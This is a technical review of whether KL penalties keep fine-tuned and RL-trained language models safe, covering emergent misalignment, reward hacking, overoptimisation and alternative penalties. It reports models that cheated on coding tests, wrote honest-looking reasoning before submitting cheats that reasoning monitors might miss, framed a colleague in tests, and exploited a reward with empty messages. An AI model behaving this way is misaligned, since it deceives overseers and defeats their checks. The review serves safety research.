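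In the distilled models that Cha and Cho studied, the penalty was one obstacle, but RL also had few examples of the missing behaviour to reinforce. Here the data supplied every correct answer, and the penalty alone prevented learning.

The second harmless task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6% and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. So the penalty doesn't always stop a model from learning a new task. This is possibly because the answers are phrases from a passage in the prompt, so the original model may already give them a fairly high probability, while it gives 4 + 2 = 8 a very low one. Most real fine-tuning tasks are probably closer to the Faroese one, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

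Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small RL test, using GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1, averaged over three seeds. It reached 78.3% at β = 0.3, and at β = 1 it fell to 61.3%, below where it started. The test measured only how well the model learned, not whether the penalty kept it safe.

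### Other safeguards

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with several alternatives on the same harmful data. The table gives general misalignment for the 7B model:

| Safeguard | Legal | Medical | Security | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Activation matching (LDIFS) | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| 5% random safe examples | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
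| 5% selected safe examples | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

LDIFS works like activation consistency training, except that both models process the same prompt. It had almost no effect, and raising its strength a hundredfold barely changed general or in-domain misalignment. This suggests that the penalty was too weak at every setting to constrain the model, so the result is poor evidence against matching activations in general.

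Unlike the other methods, mixing in safe examples holds nothing fixed. It adds ordinary questions with good answers to the training data, so a model that became malicious in general would do badly on part of the training set. Random examples reduced misalignment but often made the answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues got better results by leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. None of these misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test.

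With the selected examples, the 7B model still learned the narrow behaviour about as well as with no safeguard, and it also learned the redefined operators. This is their main advantage over the KL penalty. The 32B results were less clear, as the KL penalty left less misalignment than the selected examples did on the medical data (2.5% against 7.9%) and the security data (2.9% against 5.7%). Raising the share of selected examples from 5% to 50% brought misalignment below 0.5% on all four datasets, but it adds 50% more data to every training run.

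They also tried adding safe questions answered by the original model, much as bias-augmented consistency training uses a model's own answers as targets. The 32B model gave fewer incoherent answers with 5% of these examples than with 5% of the selected ones.

The last method in the table adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training need not encode it in the weights, and removes it afterwards. This worked very well in supervised fine-tuning, but in the RL test with GRPO it left accuracy at 66% or lower, no better than before training. In the same test, mixing in safe examples gave accuracy between 89% and 94%.

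### After the penalty is removed

Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and colleagues in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment generalised after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject because it requires smaller changes to the weights, and that it is also more stable. Training with the penalty can therefore hold a model at a narrow solution that it leaves when training continues without the penalty.

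A company that runs all the fine-tuning on its own servers can enforce the KL penalty, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model without the penalty.

Changing the training schedule does not seem to solve the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that matched the usual training loss while staying better aligned in general.

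However, experiments on how easily models become misaligned and realigned can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers removed that difference, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

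### Penalties in RL when the model can cheat

In RL, no dataset supplies harmful answers, but a flawed reward can still reinforce bad behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack their coding environments also showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests.

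The most direct evidence on the penalty comes from a reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems. They left three loopholes in the tests, described the loopholes to the models and told the models not to use them. They then ran RL with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

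All four models learned to cheat at most values of β. Lower values led to faster cheating in a separate set of runs on a 32-billion-parameter model, where β went up to 0.1. Lower values also led to somewhat more misalignment, though not consistently. Two of the most misaligned runs used the same seven-billion-parameter model, with an average misalignment score of 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In both runs, the model framed a colleague in 18% of trials of one test.

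The penalty may also have made cheating harder to catch by monitoring the models' reasoning. With β = 0.02, models more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat anyway. Golechha and colleagues saw this in comparisons on two models but warn that they ran too few seeds to claim that the penalty caused it. A causal effect would be plausible, because honest-looking reasoning stays close to the original model's text and so adds little to the KL penalty.

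These results fit the theory of the KL objective, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely even when the reward is wrong. *Wrong the Same Way*, a study of arithmetic by Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), shows that at the optimum, cheats make up the same share of rewarded answers as in the original model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the checker accepts half of a model's answers and 12.8% of those are cheats, so the model cheats 6.4% of the time. If training raises the acceptance rate to nearly 100%, the model cheats about 12.8% of the time, even though the share of cheats among accepted answers has not changed.

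Without a penalty, the share of cheats can rise or fall. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. The share of cheats started at 12.8%. It fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, because training on the other problems made the network avoid that answer. It averaged 16.0% when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, though the ten runs varied widely. A KL penalty would therefore have held back the useful drop to 2.5%.

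Another approach is to avoid the parts of the reward that are easiest to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacks often lie on sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the answer, such as its formatting, greatly changes the score. They therefore penalise the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions and requires no reference model. In one run, a small model learned to fool the language model that graded its mathematics, and its true accuracy collapsed just as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented this, and it did better than a KL penalty across their experiments.

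The theory assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, and it does not rule out cheats on broad, flat regions, which might include a trick that works on every problem. The experiments measured answer quality but did not test whether models kept refusing harmful requests.

### Refusals after RL on mathematics and code

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' responses to harmful requests before and after RL with verifiable rewards, such as rewards for correct mathematics answers or working code. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RL. It rose by about 25 points in models that had instead learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning.

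The average hides a less reassuring pattern. The largest set has 1,000 prompts, and on it the harmful responses changed as follows:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
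| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The model that improved a lot had little safe behaviour to lose. The safest starting model got worse by nearly six points, well beyond the standard errors of about one point, although it barely changed on the four smaller sets. RL still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim in the paper's subtitle that it "maintains safety guardrails" is too strong for this case.

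Cho and colleagues prove that the optimal model under the KL-penalised objective is exactly as safe as the original if success and safety are statistically independent. But they used very small penalties in their own runs, with β at 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one. None of their comparisons isolated the effect of β, because the 7B and 32B runs also differed in model size. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the difference from supervised fine-tuning is due to the penalty.

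### Staying close without a penalty

RL may preserve old behaviour even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used RL with no KL term to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. As the model improved on a new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of its old ability.

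They attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. RL reinforces the model's own successful answers, so it tends to find a solution near the original model. Suppose a model is asked to name any even digit, and it initially answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and odd digits otherwise. Doubling the probability of both correct answers gives 80% and 20%, at a reverse KL of 0.69 nats from the original model. Supervised training in which every label is "8" can reach the same perfect score, but at 2.3 nats.

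In a small image task, the forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across RL and supervised training. In the language models, it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also built supervised labels for the image task that were as close as possible to the original model's predictions. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that closeness to the original model matters more than the choice between RL and supervised training.

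*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. The correlation was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, none of which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

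RL tends to keep a model close to where it started, but this also cannot protect the model when the reward favours bad behaviour, since Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with RL.

### How far the supervised results carry over

One RL experiment varied β and measured safety, but its reward was designed to make the model safer. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), the model resisted 99.7% of attacks with β = 0.0001, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 points on a coding one. With β = 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%. The penalty preserved both the model's abilities and its unsafe behaviour. A value of 0.005 gave the best abilities and still resisted 98.3% of attacks.

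None of these studies trained the same model with RL on ordinary tasks at several values of β and then measured how often it refused harmful requests. The evidence that a KL penalty protects refusals during RL therefore comes largely from supervised fine-tuning, especially the results of Kaczér and colleagues.

Those results may not hold at the penalty strengths that developers use. Kaczér and colleagues needed λ = 0.1 to protect the model trained on legal advice, and λ = 0.01 left 23.5% of its general answers misaligned. RL runs on reasoning often use β = 0.001 or less. The two coefficients are not directly comparable, because one weighs the penalty against a prediction loss and the other against a reward. RL on mathematics also pushes a model towards harmful answers much less than training on a dataset full of them does, so a weaker penalty might be enough. But including a penalty in the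 training objective does not guarantee that it will protect refusals.

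## How a model can stay close in KL and still behave badly

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare behavior becomes much more common. Suppose a reference model takes a harmful action in one response out of a million. Training then raises the rate to 1.2% and leaves the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. The action is now about 12,000 times as common, but the reverse KL is only 0.1 nats. Forward KL, which GRPO's usual penalty pushes down, is even lower, at 0.012 nats.

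Always taking an action that the reference takes with probability q requires a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats. A model with a KL limit of 10 nats can therefore always do something that its reference does once in 22,026 responses. Over a 256-token response, 10 nats averages about 0.04 nats per token, which would look harmless in a training log.

Reverse KL rules out an action completely only if the reference gives it a probability of exactly zero, and standard language models give every token a nonzero probability. Testing the reference can miss rare misbehavior that training later amplifies. If the reference misbehaves once in 100,000 responses, a test of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it, and training can raise the rate to 1% with a KL of only 0.06 nats.

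### When the reference is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a reference model that imitates people the developer trusts. The developer wants the trained model to stay close to those people but can only measure its distance from the reference model.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence can be large between two distributions even when both are close to a third. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the trained model copies the imitator exactly. The KL from the people to the imitator is 0.01 nats, and the KL from the trained model to the imitator is zero. The KL from the trained model to the people is infinite, because the model sometimes takes an action they never take.

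Training a model to predict human text minimises the forward KL, KL(people ‖ imitator), which barely penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to things people never do. The imitator can therefore have a low KL and still sometimes do those things.

The paper's main theorem explains why an ideal imitator would leave such gaps and why an optimiser could use them. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. Each hypothesis's prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it as a program.

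An imitator learning from people's behaviour could explain its data with either of two hypotheses: "these people act as they always have" or "they act as they always have until some event first happens, and then they maximise reward". Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then can change their relative odds. In a new situation, a careful imitator therefore has to take seriously some behaviour that the people would never show.

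The next premise is that reward maximisation is simple to describe. The program can search for the actions with the highest total reward instead of listing them. Even if a huge neural network computes the reward, the program can add up the rewards it observes. The second hypothesis is therefore only slightly longer than the first. If it takes 20 extra bits, its weight is about a millionth of the first one's.

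An optimiser can then amplify that small weight. Always acting on the second hypothesis adds at most about 14 nats (20 × log 2) to the total KL divergence, however long the episode is, because after the switch the imitator updates on the new behaviour and assigns a higher probability to more of it.

By the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward while staying within a KL bound. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event and a third quantity related to the imitator's predictions, not on how safely the people being imitated behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly.

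No real system can run Solomonoff induction, and the paper doesn't calculate the bound for a realistic case, where the descriptions might need far more than 20 bits. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The claim that the policy would be harmful also assumes that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward.

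### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

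They first tried a fixed penalty per token but had trouble tuning it, because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never learned much. They therefore built a hard limit into the network, so that its reverse KL from Mixtral couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

The agents began sending empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was often empty too, and the classifier scored that reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these scores in one conversation. It used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies.

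GPT-3.5 compared the agents' transcripts with the original Mixtral's. It judged the original teacher better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7% with the 20-nat agent. It judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3% of their comparisons.

Because the total KL budget was fixed, longer conversations left the agents fewer nats per token, but their behaviour didn't become more normal. As conversations got longer, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL of a response or conversation instead of the average per token.

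The experiment supports the claim that a predictive model assigns enough probability to simple, unhuman behaviour for RL to exploit it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who keeps ignoring a student like this. Their guess is informal but plausible, so the 10-nat agent is probably more than 10 nats from the human text that Mixtral learned from.

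The experiment doesn't confirm the premise that behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple whatever the reward is. It also didn't test whether an unprecedented event can trigger a switch, and the behaviour it produced was rude rather than dangerous. There were only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little.

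### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator gives them 50%, 30% and 0%. These add up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

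If the set of hypotheses contains the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Any policy within a given KL of the imitator is then within the same KL of the people, which isn't guaranteed in general because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The imitator also gives zero probability to any action the people would never take, so a policy with a finite KL budget can't take that action either.

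The drawback is that the system sometimes stops and has to ask a person for help. An earlier theorem guarantees that these requests become rare over time, but the ideal version is impossible to compute and nobody has a practical approximation. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important hypothesis.

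A reference based on human behaviour could also rule out good actions that no person would think of. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until we want an AI to do what people can't. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and say they are aiming for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, not the best possible.

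Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, an untried scheme can improve its reward only slightly but could reduce it a lot. The agent hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted reward drops.

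### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors in the reward rather than what the reference model fails to rule out. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as V + X, where V is the response's true usefulness and X is the error. Whether a KL penalty helps depends largely on how often X is extremely large.

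A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by about c by making rewards above some large t occur with probability c/t. As t grows, these rewards can be rarer, and the policy's KL from the reference policy falls towards zero.

The table shows the cost of raising the average by at least about 10. In the heavy-tailed case the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case with probability exp(−t):

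| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, extreme rewards are so rare that reaching them requires a KL of about 10 nats, whichever threshold the policy uses. With the heavy tail, the reward can grow without limit while the KL approaches zero. The policy is then actually about as useful as the reference model, because it behaves like the reference nearly all the time and its rare exceptions score well only because of errors in the reward.

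The outcome can be much better when errors are light-tailed. If the error X and the usefulness V are independent, the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(X/β) × exp(V/β). The second factor favours useful responses exactly as it would without the error. For example, if X and V both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, half of every gain in reward is a gain in usefulness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without limit as β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty can make responses more useful.

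Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper shows how it can fail. Suppose the reward is right on average at every level of usefulness, but only moderately useful responses ever have errors. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from moderately useful responses whose errors happened to raise their reward, so selecting for high reward doesn't increase usefulness, even though all the tails are light.

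They also examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly bell-shaped, as did the larger model's scores on text from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify. They then searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. Producing the best result 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

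This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, and right-or-wrong rewards are already capped. But a capped reward can still be wrong, as in the earlier example of a faulty reward for compliance. Capping can also add errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would get the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

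### Overoptimisation in experiments

Before these theories appeared, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the harm from imperfect rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

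The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the large model's score after RL followed

score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the score would peak at 20 nats and return to its starting level at about 148. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which have the KL constraint built in.

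Gao and colleagues also compared RL with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n produced the same improvement, and the same decline, with far less KL. KL alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a method has optimised the reward. Gao and colleagues warned that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

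In one experiment, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given KL. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. That result may depend on the settings used, but a later experiment had a similar one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to exploit the language model that graded it, and penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking.

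If the penalty acts like early stopping, it can still be useful, since a developer may not know when to stop. But comparing it only with an unpenalised run that continued without limit would make it look better than it is, so a fair test should include the best checkpoint from the unpenalised run.

### Penalties that charge more for rare behaviour

Some alternatives to KL would be no safer. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how likely each action was to begin with. Raising an action from one in a million to 10% counts about the same as raising a common one from 50% to 60%, and even an action with zero probability under the reference can become possible. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If maximising the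 reward is dangerous, all the probability that moves therefore goes to dangerous actions.

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence goes the other way. It is the average, over the reference's responses, of (π/π_ref − 1)², so large increases in rare behaviour become very expensive. For an action that starts at one in a million, the three measures are:

| New probability | Total variation | Reverse KL | χ² |
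|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1.2% | 0.012 | 0.10 | 144 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. At the optimum under a KL penalty, a response's probability can grow by a factor exponential in 1/β. If the penalty includes χ², the factor grows only in proportion to 1/β. In the same compliance example, β = 0.1 gives 99.6% compliance with KL and 6% with χ².

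They illustrate the difference with a choice between four actions. In one numerical version, the reference takes a safe action, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two risky actions 0.5% of the time. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but the preference data contain neither, so the learned reward ranks them in the wrong order. The fourth action is worthless.

With β = 0.1, the KL optimum takes the bad risky action about 60% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.20, less than the reference's 0.255. The χ² optimum takes it about 2% of the time and earns 0.49. The same β is stricter under χ², but that explains only part of the gap. Even the best β for KL gives only about 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the bad action also keeps the model taking the worthless one.

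Huang and colleagues turn this into a small change to DPO. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting model does nearly as well as any policy that the reference's data cover well. Their method keeps a KL term alongside χ² because χ² alone can reduce the probability of a low-reward response to exactly zero. For example, it could eliminate refusals if a faulty reward scored them low and β were small enough.

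A χ² penalty also blocks useful discoveries. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million problem-solving method with β = 0.1, the model can use the method 2.2% of the time under a KL penalty but only 0.0006% of the time under a χ² penalty.

χ² also helps with heavy tails. For any reward with a finite variance, the average gain can't exceed the reward's standard deviation times the square root of χ². In the three rows of the heavy-tail example, χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100 million while KL falls towards zero, so a limit on χ² would rule out the trick.

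Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply to Kwa and colleagues with a broader result. They use Rényi divergences, a family that includes a version of χ², and prove that a fixed limit on such a divergence also limits the gain in reward. The guarantee covers reward tails that fall like exp(−√t), for instance, but not like 1/t³. In their experiments, stronger Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did. The heavy tails in these experiments were artificial, because common open reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

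### Limiting where the behaviour leads

A penalty on actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that doses insulin. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than the reference policy does. Each dose is close to normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

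They therefore penalise differences in occupancy, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They assume that the imperfect reward and the true reward have a correlation of c under the reference policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [measured gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

where χ² compares the occupancies of the two policies. With a correlation of 0.9 and a measured gain of 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. Once χ² passes about 5.3, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

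They compared penalties in five settings, where higher true reward is better and each row has its own scale:

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
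| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

These results are also some of the best evidence for KL. The ordinary KL penalty prevented a disaster in every setting and clearly improved on the reference in traffic control. But the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. In RLHF, where each response is a single action, penalising occupancy adds nothing, and χ²'s small lead over KL is within the variation between runs. The difference should matter more for language models that act over many turns or use tools.

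Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish the situations the two policies reach, and any errors in that network weaken the guarantee.

### Keeping KL and changing the reward

KL is still the most popular penalty in RLHF as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which adds that many other penalties have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

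How much harm a KL penalty does depends on how good the reference is. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, training without a penalty reduced cheating. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *iADD* (2026), a study of image generators, found that a KL penalty made reward hacking less likely but worked less well than the paper's own method, which uses no KL term.

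Another option is to keep the KL penalty and make the reward more cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a simple rule for a reward that is uncertain, for example because several reward models disagree. If the estimates have mean μ and variance σ², training uses

μ − σ²/(2β)

With β = 0.1, a response with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.25. One with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.55, so training prefers the response that the reward models agree on. The variance penalty targets rare, strange responses more directly than KL does, as long as the reward models disagree about them. If they all make the same mistake, σ² is small and the response keeps nearly all of its mistaken reward.
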